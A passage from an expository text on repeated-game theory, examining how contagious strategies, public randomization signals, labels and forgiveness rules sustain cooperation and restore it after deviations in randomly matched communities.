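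Kandori's theorem covers such cases by assuming that l is large enough. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that, for every g and every population size, the contagious strategy is a sequential equilibrium if l and δ are above certain thresholds. Pei objects that the required l becomes implausibly large as the group grows. This criticism is fair when the temptation is small, but less so when it is large. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) chose payoffs for a laboratory game that amount to g = l = 1, with δ = 0.9. They checked Kandori's two conditions for every even group size from 2 to 30 and found that both always held, although the simple bound would have required an l of 28 in the largest group. Ellison removed the need for a large l by letting a shared random signal end the punishment.

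The size of l and the players' patience determine whether people want to follow the strategy. Once people do follow it, the number of defectors grows in the same way regardless of either. A deviation rate of zero is then stationary, and every player is making the best possible choice, but one mistake still moves the population away from it permanently. A single person who always defected would have the same effect.

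Wolitzky also credits Harrington with early work on contagion. Harrington's *Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma* (1995) studies a large economy in which people deal with some partners regularly, expect never to meet certain others again, and know little about anyone's past conduct. In this economy, it can be optimal to follow the same rule of thumb with regular partners and strangers, and this rule produces cooperation in all encounters.

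### When retaliation hurts the victim

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always raises the current period's payoff, so a victim who retaliates at least gains something immediately. In many other situations retaliation is costly from the start. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, illustrate this with a market of n sellers and n buyers. In each period every seller meets a random buyer, and the two choose simultaneously. The seller's payoff comes first:

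| | Buyer picks the high-priced product | Buyer picks the low-priced product |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes a high effort | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Seller makes a low effort | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low effort is always better for the seller in the short run, but the buyer's best choice depends on the seller's effort. Suppose everyone plays high effort and high price until they meet a deviation, and low effort and low price from then on. If a seller shirks in the first period, the cheated buyer has to assume that the other n − 1 sellers are still honest. In the second period, this buyer's expected payoff is (2n − 3)/n from the high-priced product and (n − 1)/n from the low-priced one, or 1.97 and 0.99 with 100 sellers. Retaliating would therefore lower the buyer's payoff immediately, and also later by turning another seller into a shirker. Deb and González-Díaz prove that for n > 2 this simple form of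 contagion is not a sequential equilibrium, however patient the players are.

Their solution is to delay the punishment until the victims believe that many others are about to punish too. The game begins with two trust-building phases:

1. For a long first phase, sellers make a high effort and buyers pick the high-priced product. A buyer who meets a shirking seller carries on as normal until the phase ends, then switches to the low-priced product for good.
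2. In a second phase, sellers make a low effort while buyers still pick the high-priced product, at a loss.
3. After that, high effort and high price continue forever. Anyone who meets a deviation in the second or third phase switches permanently to low effort or the low-priced product.

If a seller shirks in period 1, the victim will start to retaliate in the second phase, and contagion will ruin the seller's trade in the third phase whatever the seller does in the meantime. If the first phase is long enough, the seller's best plan is therefore to keep shirking until it ends, earning 3 each period instead of 2. With 100 buyers and a first phase of 1,000 periods, the probability that a given buyer never meets this seller is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the seller will have cheated practically every buyer by the end of the phase.

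Each cheated buyer can work out that retaliating during the first phase would be pointless, because only one seller is shirking. At the start of the second phase, the buyer expects almost all the other buyers to switch, so not switching would preserve little cooperation. Switching also raises the buyer's current payoff from −1 to 0, because sellers are making a low effort by then.

The second phase also matters in an unlikely case. A buyer who met a shirking seller in every period of the first phase would infer that it was the same seller each time and that no other buyer knew. The buyer might then want to keep quiet to protect future trade. But the seller doesn't know there was only one victim and will keep shirking in the third phase, which will start a contagion anyway. If the second phase is long, the buyer does better to retaliate at once and avoid the losses.

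The argument depends on what people believe when they meet a deviation. Deb and González-Díaz assume that early mistakes are vastly more likely than late ones. Even a player who first meets a deviation long into the third phase therefore concludes that a seller shirked in period 1 and that most people are already defecting. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief, but it is a strong assumption. A player who attributed the deviation to a recent mistake would expect most others to still be honest, and would again be reluctant to retaliate.

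Trust-building makes the threat credible but doesn't make the norm more stable, and it can hide the damage. If one of the 100 sellers begins shirking in period 1, about 1% of sellers shirk throughout the 1,000 periods of the first phase, and every buyer behaves normally. Then almost all the buyers switch in the same period. The share of people who deviate stays small and steady until then, so it gives no warning of the switch.

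This norm recovers only from mistakes by buyers. If a buyer picks the low-priced product during the first phase, the seller ignores it and trade returns to normal in the next period. The seller can safely ignore the mistake because the buyer has lost money by it, so no punishment is needed to deter buyers from repeating it.

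## What do Kandori's and Ellison's weaker definitions require?

Kandori and Ellison both wanted to rule out norms under which one mistake ends cooperation permanently. Both called the property they required "global stability". "Eventual return" is a better name, because the property is weaker than convergence of the deviation rate from every starting point. In Min's wording, Ellison's version requires that the players' continuation payoffs eventually return to the cooperative level after any finite history, with probability one.

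A continuation payoff is the discounted payoff a player expects from some period onwards, on the scale of a single period. Call it Vᵢ(t) for player i from period t, and let V* be its value when nobody has deviated. Eventual return requires that, for every finite history and every player,

Vᵢ(t) → V* with probability one as t → ∞,

provided that everyone follows the norm after that history.

The two versions differ slightly. Ellison's needs the clause about probability because a random draw decides when a punishment ends, and an endless run of unlucky draws is conceivable, although it has probability zero. Kandori's version, as Carmona restates it, has no such clause and starts from any state instead of any history.

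The difference between states and histories usually doesn't matter, but it does for Takahashi's norm, under which people cooperate with a probability equal to their partner's score. If every score is zero, nobody ever cooperates again. But no finite history brings every score to zero when δ > g/(1 + g), since each defection removes only a fraction of the offender's score. With δ = 0.9 and g = 1, ten defections in a row by everybody leave scores of 0.31, and if l > g, cooperation still recovers. In that case Takahashi's norm has eventual return after any history of play, but not after a shock that sets every score to zero directly.

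### How the requirement compares with strong global stability

The condition "any finite history" is demanding because it includes histories in which everyone has defected for years. It also covers memories and records that the deviation rate can miss. However, it assumes that the deviations have stopped.

The word "eventually" is much less demanding, because it limits neither the waiting time nor how far deviation spreads in the meantime. If a community responds to each offence with one period in which everybody defects, cooperation would resume a million periods after a million offences, and the norm would still qualify. The wait can be even longer if the length of a punishment is random. If a punishment ends with probability 1/2 after its first period, 1/3 after its second, 1/4 after its third and so on, it lasts longer than n periods with probability 1/(n + 1). It therefore ends with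 probability one, but its average length is infinite.

Strong global stability is about people's actions, while eventual return is about their payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with g < 1 + l, the two definitions agree once recovery is complete. Only mutual cooperation gives a pair a total of 2, so everyone must cooperate for everyone's payoff to return to 1. If g were equal to 1 + l, a pair with one cooperator and one defector would also earn a total of 2. Each pair could then toss a coin to decide who defects, and everyone would have an expected payoff of 1 despite a deviation rate of 50%.

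During the recovery, a player's continuation payoff can be close to its usual level even when the deviation rate is 100%. With δ = 0.99, a player who faces ten periods of universal defection followed by full cooperation has a continuation payoff of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which is only a tenth below the payoff from full cooperation throughout.

Discounting can even hide a permanent collapse in cooperation. Pei considers Ellison's construction without public randomization when each player has a small chance of being forced to defect in every period. Cooperation breaks down in the long run, but payoffs at the start of the game are close to 1 if players are very patient and mistakes are very rare.

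### When everyone punishes

Dal Bó (2005), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, studied patient players who meet in random pairs and see everything in their community. In the simplest norm, people play normally if nobody has deviated in the last T periods. Otherwise, everyone plays the action that most limits a partner's payoff, which is D in the prisoner's dilemma.

If one person in a community of 100 defects, the deviation rate is 1% in that period, 100% for the next T periods and then zero. If 30 people defect at once, the rate starts at 30% and then follows the same path. Cooperation always resumes T periods after the last offence, so the norm has eventual return. But it isn't locally stable, because even the smallest shock first makes the whole population play D.

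An offender gains g once and loses a payoff of 1 in each of the T punishment periods. The threat therefore works if

g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δᵀ.

With δ = 0.9, two periods of punishment are enough when g = 1, and four when g = 3. People are willing to punish because D is the best reply to D. In other games, punishing may lower the punisher's payoff, so Dal Bó's norm treats a failure to punish as a new deviation, which restarts the T periods.

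With this norm, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Such an outcome can be very unequal. In one of Dal Bó's examples, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, and a person who defects on a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator loses 3. Three "serfs" cooperate with everyone and a "king" always defects. The king earns 4 per period and each serf earns 1/3 on average. If any deviation would lead everyone to defect permanently, the serfs are willing to keep cooperating when δ is at least 0.9. The usual deviation rate in this society is 25%. With a punishment of limited length and sufficiently patient players, the rate would return to 25% after a shock, with the king defecting and the serfs cooperating as before.

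### When only offenders pay

Collective punishment also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Dal Bó calls punishment personal if the way two people who have never deviated treat each other doesn't depend on what anyone else has done.

Punishing only the offender can remove innocent people's reason to obey. Suppose one serf has deviated and people defect against that serf alone. Each obedient serf earns 0 from the offender, 2 from the other obedient serf and −3 from the king, for an average of −1/3. The offender earns 0, so the obedient serfs would rather be offenders too.

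Dal Bó's solution is to make offenders compensate the people who punish them. For T periods, the last person to deviate has to cooperate while each partner defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner then earns 1 + g and the offender gets −l. An offender who refuses must restart the T periods.

After one offence in a community of 100, the deviation rate stays at 1% for T more periods, because only the offender's partner defects, and then drops to zero. After 30 simultaneous offences, the rate drops immediately from 30% to zero, because the norm does not punish simultaneous deviations. This is consistent with equilibrium, which requires only that no one gain by deviating alone, but a group that could coordinate could cheat without being punished.

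In a large community, nobody can keep track of what everyone has done. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* addresses this by giving each member a label that changes in a systematic way. Kandori's other main result in the paper is that a community with such labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

Dal Bó gives an example of a label from surfing camps. A surfer who takes too many waves from others has to wear a bright pink jersey the next day, and everyone else may then take that surfer's waves.

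Dal Bó also constructs a norm with labels that, like Kandori's, punishes only offenders. Each player has a visible counter between 0 and T. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rules are:

- If both counters are at 0, both players cooperate.
- If the counters differ, the player with the higher counter cooperates and the other defects.
- If the counters are equal and above 0, both defect.
- A player who breaks these rules goes to T, and a player who follows them moves one step closer to 0.

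Under these rules, people defect only against partners whose counters are above 0. If a share b of the population offends in the same period, everyone who meets an offender defects, so the deviation rate stays at b for T periods and then drops to zero. Whatever the starting counters, they all reach 0 within T periods, and until then the deviation rate never exceeds the share of players with positive counters. This norm is therefore globally stable even in the strong sense, if we measure the shock by how many counters are above 0.

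Patient players also have a reason to follow the rules. Breaking them can raise the current payoff by at most g or l, but the offender's counter will still be at 1 when everyone else's is back at 0, and in that period the offender will earn −l instead of 1. It is therefore sufficient that neither g nor l exceeds δᵀ(1 + l). With g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9, this holds for any T from 1 to 6, so one period of compensation is enough to deter offences.

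Labels can do this only if the system that updates them distinguishes an offence from a punishment. This requires information about both partners' labels as well as their actions.

### Why the innocent need others to be forgiven

Forgiveness matters for innocent players as well as offenders. Suppose guilt lasts forever, and two players defect against each other whenever at least one of them is guilty. Consider a community of 1,000 with δ = 0.99 and g = 1, where nearly everyone is already guilty. An innocent player who cheats another innocent player gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later match with an innocent partner. If there are n other innocent players, the expected discounted loss is 99n/999, which exceeds 1 only if n is at least 11. If n is smaller, innocent players would cheat each other too.

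It would take hundreds of offences to reach that point, but a sequential equilibrium must hold after such histories too. Kandori therefore included forgiveness in the norm. If the guilty can become innocent again, there will be plenty of cooperative partners again, and an innocent player who cheats now will miss some of that cooperation.

Dal Bó describes a version with only two labels, guilty and nice, and credits Kandori with the idea of changing labels at random. Guilty players who accept their punishment become nice again with probability p each period. Suppose p = 0.1, δ = 0.99, and guilty players defect instead of compensating anyone. In a large population where everyone else is guilty, a nice player who cheats can expect to lose cooperation with a present value of about 4.6, so cheating leaves the player worse off as long as g is below that.

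Forgiveness after a fixed time is less effective on its own. If everyone else offended last period, they will all regain their innocence one period before a player who offends now. The new offender loses only one period of cooperation, worth δᵀ, and will cheat if g is larger than δᵀ. Making offenders compensate innocent partners solves this problem, because an innocent player then earns 1 + g from each guilty partner. A player therefore loses most by becoming guilty when many partners are guilty.

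Dal Bó points out that Kandori's theorem requires a stage game in which the norm can reward punishers immediately. A community that is willing to punish innocent people too doesn't need this condition.

### Peak and duration

Dal Bó's norm for such communities labels players with counters that spread from partner to partner. After an offence, both partners' counters go to T. In each later period, if either partner's counter is positive, both defect, and both then carry the higher of their two counters minus one. All the counters that trace back to the same offence reach zero in the same period, so people know when to start cooperating again. In *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction and local communication*, conversations between neighbours play a similar role by resolving differences in what they expect each other to do next.

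The table compares four of Dal Bó's norms in a community of 100 with T = 5. All four are equilibria if g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9. The figures for the spreading labels are approximate averages.

| Norm | Deviation rate after one offence | Deviation rate after 30 simultaneous offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public information, everyone punished | 1%, then 100% for five periods, then 0 | 30%, then 100% for five periods, then 0 |
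| Public information, last offender punished | 1%, then 1% for five periods, then 0 | 30%, then 0 |
| Labels that spread | 1%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 49%, then 0 | 30%, 76%, 95%, then nearly 100% for three periods, then 0 |
| Labels for offenders only | 1%, then 1% for five periods, then 0 | 30%, then 30% for five periods, then 0 |

Under all four norms, deviation eventually returns to its usual rate, and recovery from one offence takes equally long. But that offence leads to about 500 defections if everyone punishes, about 100 if labels spread, and 6 if only the offender is punished. It is therefore useful to measure both the peak (the highest deviation rate after the shock) and the duration (the time until the rate is back within a chosen distance of its stationary value).

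Even strong global stability puts no practical limit on the peak. In a very large population, the norm with spreading labels is globally stable in the strong sense, because all counters reach zero within T periods and a sufficiently small shock has a small peak. But with T = 5, a very small shock grows about 64-fold before it disappears, and a shock of 1% peaks at 47%.

A low peak doesn't guarantee a short duration either. When bad standing lasted for life, the deviation rate peaked at 56% after the computer fault, but it took 63 periods for half of the excess in bad standing to disappear. Collective punishment with T = 2 would raise the deviation rate to 100% but end two periods later.

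If players are patient and shocks are rare, it may matter only that cooperation eventually returns. Five periods of universal defection reduce the continuation payoff by 41% if δ = 0.9, but by only 0.5% if δ = 0.999. If shocks are thousands of periods apart, such a collapse makes little difference to a patient player's lifetime payoff.

In large populations, someone is almost always making a mistake. Dal Bó argues that this makes a return to normal play especially important, since otherwise we would hardly ever observe the norm. This is a good argument against permanent punishment, but it also counts against punishing everyone for a limited time. Suppose each player makes a mistake with probability 0.1% per period and T = 2. If people kept following the collective norm, they would play normally only when the last two periods were free of mistakes. This would happen 82% of the time with 100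 players, 14% with 1,000 and practically never with 10,000. If only offenders were labelled, the same mistakes would keep the deviation rate at around 0.3%, whatever the population size.

Contagious norms with a shared signal have a similar problem. Ellison found that cooperation remains nearly efficient with a little noise, but how much noise the equilibrium can tolerate may depend on the number of players. Dilmé objects that once people make mistakes, the whole society swings between total cooperation and total defection. People will cooperate under such a norm only if they are nearly certain that no contagion is under way, so mistakes must be rare across the whole population. In a large society, each person must therefore go a very long time without making one.

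## How does a shared signal restart cooperation?

Under Kandori's contagious strategy, no player can end the defection alone. Ellison addressed this with public randomization, in which all players see the same random number every period. When the number is high enough, they all forgive past defections and return to cooperation together.

### The strategy

In Min's account of Ellison's strategy, every player is in either a cooperative phase or a punishment phase. The community has a fixed threshold q between 0 and 1. Before each period's matches, everyone sees a new random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

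- Everyone starts in the cooperative phase and plays C.
- If both partners play C, both stay in the cooperative phase, whatever the next number is.
- If either partner plays D, both wait for the next number. If it is q or lower, they enter the punishment phase. If it is above q, they carry on cooperating as if nothing had happened.
- A player in the punishment phase plays D against everyone. The next number then decides again between more punishment and a return to cooperation.

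While punishment lasts, it spreads from partner to partner as it does under Kandori's strategy, which is the special case q = 1. A number above q ends punishment across the whole community. The numbers appear whether or not anyone has defected, and players in the cooperative phase ignore them. A published lottery result could serve as the signal because nobody has to find out whether an offence has occurred.

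A punishment phase lasts more than n periods with probability qⁿ. If q is below 1, this probability goes to zero as n grows, so the norm has eventual return.

### The two constraints

For the strategy to be a sequential equilibrium, people must be unwilling to start a contagion but willing to carry one on. Let f(k) be the payoff that a punisher expects, on the scale of a single period, when k players including that punisher are in the punishment phase. Nobody starts a contagion if

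(1 − δ)g ≤ δq[1 − f(2)].

The left-hand side is the immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator, and the right-hand side is the expected loss. With probability q, the next period begins with two punishers, the offender and the victim, and the offender's expected payoff is then f(2) instead of 1.

A punisher who meets a cooperator must prefer to defect, which requires

(1 − δ)g ≥ δq[f(j) − f(j + 1)] for every j ≥ 3.

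If the punisher played C, the partner would not start punishing, and the next period would begin with j punishers instead of j + 1. Here j is at least 3 because at least one other player is already punishing, and a third will have started by the next period even if this partner has not. Against another punisher, playing C only lowers the punisher's payoff by l, as before, so D is at least as good whenever l is not negative.

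The two constraints on q conflict. Pei explains that a larger q strengthens the incentive to cooperate in the cooperative phase but weakens the incentive to punish. The only reason to spare a partner is to slow the contagion, which matters less if an amnesty will stop it anyway. In their 2014 paper, Camera and Gioffré likewise find that a restart signal makes deterrence harder and punishment easier. They compare the amnesty to a chance to renegotiate, which leaves an offender with less to lose.

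### Why one threshold satisfies both

Defecting on a cooperator always gains the player g and adds one punisher to the population. Both constraints therefore compare g with the harm that one more punisher does to the player, and they differ only in how many others are already punishing. Ellison's proof relies on this harm shrinking as the number of punishers grows.

To see why, fix the whole sequence of future pairings and compare two contagions. One starts with k punishers, and the other starts with the same k plus one more. The additional punisher makes a difference to a given player in some later period only if three things are true:

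- No amnesty has come in the meantime.
- The player's partner in that period has caught the contagion from the additional punisher, directly or through others.
- The partner would not have caught it from the original k.

In that case the player gets 0 from a partner who would otherwise have been worth 1 + g. If p_t(k) is the probability of such a meeting t periods from now, leaving amnesties aside, then

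f(k) − f(k + 1) = (1 − δ)(1 + g) Σ (δq)ᵗ p_t(k),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Raising k doesn't change whom the additional punisher would reach, but it makes it more likely that the original punishers have reached the same people first. So p_t(k) never rises with k, and neither does the harm. Mathematically, f is convex.

Now choose q so that a player in the cooperative phase is exactly indifferent between C and D. Defecting until the next amnesty is then worth as much as cooperating, which means that f(1) = 1. The first constraint becomes

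(1 − δ)g = δq[f(1) − f(2)],

which has the same form as the second constraint, with equality. By convexity, f(j) − f(j + 1) is no larger than f(1) − f(2) for any j ≥ 3, so the second constraint holds too. A player who is just indifferent to starting a contagion is therefore willing to carry one on, whatever that player believes about how many others are punishing.

It remains to show that such a q exists. Insert the formula for f(1) − f(2) and divide by 1 − δ:

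g = (1 + g) Σ (δq)ᵗ⁺¹ p_t(1).

The discount factor δ and the threshold q appear only as the product δq, because a future period matters for deterrence only to the extent that players care about it and the punishment is still going on. When q = 1, punishment is endless. In that case, as δ goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side rises from 0 to 1 + g, and it equals g at exactly one value of δ. This value, written δ̲, is the discount factor at which endless punishment is just enough to deter deviation.

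More patient players would find endless punishment more than sufficient. For them, the community can keep the product at δ̲ by setting

q(δ) = δ̲/δ.

Ellison's strategy works for every δ from δ̲ up to 1, any population size, any positive g, and any nonnegative l. It does not need a large l because it weakens punishment until people no longer want to prevent the punishment.

### Four players

With four players, we can compute everything by hand. Write a for δq. The earlier condition for deterring an offence in a group of four carries over with a in place of δ, and both sides now count payoffs only until the next amnesty. Setting (1 + g)(3 + a)/(3 − a) equal to 1/(1 − a) and rearranging gives

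g(3 + a)(1 − a) = a(1 + a).

For g = 1 this reduces to 2a² + 3a − 3 = 0, so a ≈ 0.686. As a check, the offender and a cooperator both expect to earn about 3.19 until the amnesty (2 × 3.686/2.314 for the offender and 1/0.314 for the cooperator).

The second constraint holds comfortably. When two players are punishing, a punisher who spares a cooperator has, again, a 1/3 chance of meeting the last cooperator in the next period, and that meeting is worth 2. Sparing the partner is therefore worth 0.686 × 2/3, or about 0.46, but the punisher gives up 1 to do it. By comparison, the first offence causes the offender later harm worth 1.00, exactly equal to the gain from offending.

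At δ = 0.95, the threshold is q = 0.686/0.95, or about 0.72. After an offence, there is a 28% chance that the next number triggers an immediate amnesty, so no punishment happens. If punishment begins, it lasts 1/(1 − q), or 3.6 periods, on average, and longer than ten periods about 4% of the time.

| Discount factor δ | Threshold q | Average length of a punishment phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 50 periods |
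| 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 3.3 |

As δ approaches 1, the average length falls to 1/(1 − 0.686), or about 3.2 periods. Patient players give more weight to each lost period of cooperation, so fewer lost periods are needed. With δ = 0.95, a player's expected payoff is still 0.84 when all four are defecting, because cooperation will probably resume soon.

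The offender breaks even on average, so the expected loss from the offence falls on the other three. The victim loses 1 + l in the period of the offence and then has the same prospects as the offender, which are worse than full cooperation by g. The victim's total expected loss is therefore 1 + l + g, or 2 + l when g = 1.

### Longer punishments in larger communities

In a larger community, defection takes longer to spread to the offender's future partners, so punishment has to last longer. If g = 1 and players are very patient, punishment lasts an average of about 3 periods with four players, 9 with a hundred and 29 with a million.

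A rough calculation shows what this means for stability. Suppose a contagion needs about T periods to take over a large community, and let P be the probability that no amnesty comes before then. Until the takeover, the offender earns about g more per period than a cooperator would. After it, the offender earns 1 less per period until the amnesty. For very patient players, the expected number of periods is (1 − P)/(1 − q) in the profitable stretch and P/(1 − q) in the costly one. The offender has to break even, so

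g(1 − P) = P, or P = g/(1 + g).

The chance that a single offence leads nearly everyone to defect before the amnesty comes does not depend on population size. It is about one in two if g = 1 and about one in eleven if g = 0.1, whether in a town of a thousand or a city of a million. Ellison's norm brings the deviation rate back to zero, but even a shock that is tiny relative to the population can spread to nearly everyone first.

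### Room for error in the threshold

Exact indifference simplifies the proof but gives players no positive reason to cooperate. Ellison could replace it with strict incentives because f is strictly convex. If q is slightly above δ̲/δ, players strictly prefer to cooperate in the cooperative phase, and punishers still strictly prefer to punish. These strict preferences let the equilibrium survive a small amount of noise.

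The range of thresholds that work depends on the payoffs. With four players and g = 0.1, the first constraint requires δq to be at least 0.210. For punishers to be willing to punish even when l is zero, the second requires δq(1 + g)/3 ≤ g, so δq can be at most 0.273. At δ = 0.9, any threshold between 0.233 and 0.303 satisfies both. Under endless punishment with the same δ, a punisher who spared a cooperator would gain 0.33 and lose only 0.1, so punishers would spare cooperators unless l was large enough to deter them.

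The slack also allows players to differ in patience. Each player's incentives depend on their own discount factor, which the community may not know. In the example, q = 0.27 satisfies both constraints for every player with a discount factor above about 0.78. According to Min, Ellison proved that, in general, a single strategy can work for all sufficiently patient players.

### The signal's two jobs

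In this equilibrium, the signal sets the severity of the punishment, through the choice of q, and also makes everyone return to cooperation in the same period.

Players have to return to cooperation at the same time because cooperating is only attractive when everybody else cooperates. A player who returns alone while all the others defect just loses l, as under Kandori's strategy. Even one remaining punisher can deter players from cooperating. In the group of four with g = 1, a player who knows that one of the others is still punishing gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator and loses at most 0.46 later. Players are unwilling to be the first to stop because of the same convexity that makes them willing to carry on a contagion.

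We can see how much the second job matters by taking it away and leaving the first in place. Let every player in a very large population draw a private number instead of watching a public one, with q = 0.9, and assume that everyone follows the rule even when it is against their interest. A player punishes next period if either partner defected this period and the player's own number is 0.9 or lower. The deviation rate x then follows

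x(t+1) = 0.9[1 − (1 − x(t))²].

When each person draws their own number and everyone starts out defecting, the deviation rate falls to 90% after one period and settles at about 89%. People keep pardoning others, but they soon meet someone who hasn't and start punishing again. If everyone starts out cooperating, a small shock makes the deviation rate grow by 80% per period at first. With a public number and the same q, each punisher still has a 10% chance of an amnesty per period, but everyone would be cooperating again after ten periods on average.

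With Dal Bó's spreading counters, described in the previous section, players return to cooperation at the same time without a public signal. But partners must see each other's labels, whereas Ellison's players know nothing about their partners.

### Interleaved games

Ellison also showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium without a public signal. His method, which Wolitzky calls threading, uses the calendar to make the punishment milder.

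A community could treat each day of the week as a separate game, so that what people do on a Tuesday depends only on what they have seen on earlier Tuesdays. Someone who meets a defector on a Tuesday defects on all later Tuesdays but cooperates as usual on other days. The contagion therefore spreads only on Tuesdays.

More generally, the periods can be divided among N games. The first game is played in periods 0, N, 2N and so on, and the second in periods 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 and so on. Within each game, players use the ordinary contagious strategy with q = 1, which needs no signal. Rounds of the same game are N periods apart, so a payoff in the next round counts δᴺ times as much as the same payoff now. A very patient player therefore has the same incentives as a much less patient one.

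Ellison first uses strict convexity to show that, for a range of discount factors just above δ̲, endless contagion deters offences and people are still willing to punish. If δ is close enough to 1, the powers δ, δ², δ³ and so on lie so close together that at least one of them, δᴺ, falls within this range. The community then runs N games. Pei states the lemma behind this second step for any repeated game of complete information: an outcome that is an equilibrium outcome throughout some interval of discount factors is also one for all discount factors close enough to 1.

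In the group of four with g = 0.1, the range is 0.210 to 0.273. For players with δ = 0.9, thirteen games are enough, since 0.9¹³ is about 0.254, which falls within that range. A victim can no longer gain by slowing the contagion, because a spared partner won't matter again until thirteen periods later.

So cooperation is again a sequential equilibrium, and an offence now damages only one period in thirteen. But the equilibrium lacks eventual return, because the damage is permanent. Once a contagion has taken over one of the games, everyone defects in that game forever, so the deviation rate repeats a cycle of zero for twelve periods and 100% in the thirteenth. A player's continuation payoff moves between about 0.87 and 0.96 and never gets back to 1. An offence in another game permanently destroys that game too.

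More patient players need more games, so each game covers a smaller share of the periods. With δ = 0.99, the group could run 138 games, and one offence would eventually spoil less than 1% of all periods.

Calendar time can thus replace the signal in its first function, by making punishment rarer instead of shorter. It can't serve the second function through an amnesty on a date that everyone knows. Suppose all offences were forgiven every 1 January. Nobody could be punished for defecting on 31 December, so everyone would defect that day. Because they would do so whatever happened on 30 December, they would have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day of the year. The random draw avoids this because players never know that the current period is the last one before an amnesty.

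Wolitzky considers it debatable whether either construction is realistic. Threading seems less plausible because people would have to agree on the number of games, keep a separate memory for each, and cooperate with the community on Wednesday even if it cheated them on Tuesday.

In some settings, the division into games is less artificial. In *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, Camera and Gioffré (2024) studied players who change partners at random every T periods, much as consultants move from project to project. The temptation to defect is greatest in the last period of a partnership, because the partner has no later period in which to punish directly. Under their norm, the community punishes a defection only in the same period of later partnerships. If someone defects in the last period of a four-period partnership, for example, defection spreads through the last periods of later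 partnerships. Two players who both know about the original defection then defect in the fourth period and cooperate in the other three.

Here everyone can see when partnerships begin and end, so people know from the matching schedule when to punish and when to cooperate. The norm has the same trade-off as threading. In a group of four with g = 1, the discount factor needed to deter an offence rises from 0.69 when partners change every period to 0.83 when they change every two periods and 0.91 when they change every four. But longer partnerships also make patient players more willing to punish, since they lose less cooperation by punishing. This norm doesn't have eventual return either, because people go on defecting in one period out of four after the contagion has spread to everyone.

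### What a coordination device needs

A signal can restart cooperation only if every player sees it. A player who misses the amnesty and keeps defecting as punishment has the same effect as a new offender. If each of 100 players independently has a 1% chance of missing the announcement, all of them see it only 37% of the time. The other 63% of the time, at least one player would still be defecting when the rest returned to cooperation, and defection would spread again.

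Players also need to be confident that the others have seen the signal. If the threshold is exactly δ̲/δ, they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting even when everybody else returns, so the slightest doubt makes them defect. With a higher threshold, they would return despite some doubt about the others. In the group of four with g = 1 and δ = 0.95, raising q from 0.72 to 0.9 raises the expected later loss from defecting on a fully cooperative group from 1 to about 4.3, while the immediate gain stays at 1. But it also lengthens the average punishment phase from 3.6 periods to ten.

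A shared signal can fail to restart cooperation if people read it differently. If half the community believes the threshold is 0.72 and the other half believes it is 0.80, one half returns to cooperation while the other keeps punishing whenever the number falls between the two, which happens 8% of the time.

A laboratory game by Duffy and Ochs shows that people can all see a signal without coming to agree on what it means. After every round, all players saw a random number from 1 to 100, and the game ended if it was above 90. The players could also have used lower numbers as Ellison's theory suggests, for instance by treating anything from 70 to 90 as an amnesty, but nobody told them to. When partners changed at random, cooperation fell towards zero as the players gained experience. It jumped in the first round of many newly announced games, which people readily understand as a fresh start.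 Duffy and Ochs attribute these jumps to a few players who kept trying to get cooperation going, some of whom gave up as the session went on.

Offenders must also be unable to influence the device. An offender who could declare an amnesty at will would collect g, declare one and start again. Even limited influence can undo deterrence. With four players, g = 1, δ = 0.95 and q = 0.72, there is a 28% chance of an amnesty in each period. If an offender could raise it to 40%, the expected loss from an offence would fall from 1 to about 0.39, well below the gain. A lottery meets this requirement, but a council that grants pardons on request may not if offenders can influence it.

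Online marketplaces have a related problem, except that one person restarts instead of the whole community. Wolitzky notes that a trader with a bad record can usually leave and come back under a new name, so no punishment can push an established trader's prospects below a newcomer's. He describes how Friedman and Resnick addressed this by imposing dues on newcomers in a prisoner's dilemma with random matching. Newcomers always cooperate, and established traders sometimes defect against them, which makes starting again under a new name less attractive. Friedman and Resnick also showed that if players sometimes make mistakes, the ability to change names limits average payoffs, however patient the players are. Dues bring payoffs close to that limit, but they consist of defections against people who have done nothing wrong, so as long as newcomers keep arriving, the deviation rate stays above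 zero even when nobody breaks the rules.

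## Can deviation die out without first spreading?

Under Ellison's norm, cooperation returns, but a single offence can first lead almost everyone to defect. Other norms keep a shock near its original size because each defection causes, on average, no more than about one other. But the punishment fades along with the shock, and if it fades too quickly, it no longer deters anyone.

### Copying and forgiving

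Dilmé studied a community of N people who, as under Kandori's contagious strategy, see only their own matches. In each period everyone meets a random partner, and chance makes one of the two the helper and the other the receiver. Helping costs the helper ℓ. A receiver who gets no help loses g, which is larger than ℓ. (In this game g is the loss that help prevents, not the gain from defecting on a cooperator.)

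In the best equilibrium of the type Dilmé analyses, people mostly repeat what happened in their last match:

- Someone who gave or received help last period helps.
- Someone whose partner refused to help last period refuses.
- Someone who refused last period refuses again, except that with a small probability φ they forgive and help.

Let x be the share of people who would refuse if chance made them the helper. Half the time, such a person is the receiver instead. If the partner helps, the would-be refuser becomes helpful again. The other half of the time, the person refuses, the victim starts refusing too, and the refuser continues with probability 1 − φ. One would-be refuser therefore leaves behind an average of ½(2 − φ), which gives

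expected x(t+1) = (1 − φ/2) x(t).

The slope is the same at every deviation rate, so by the slope test, the expected rate falls towards zero from every starting point if φ is above zero.

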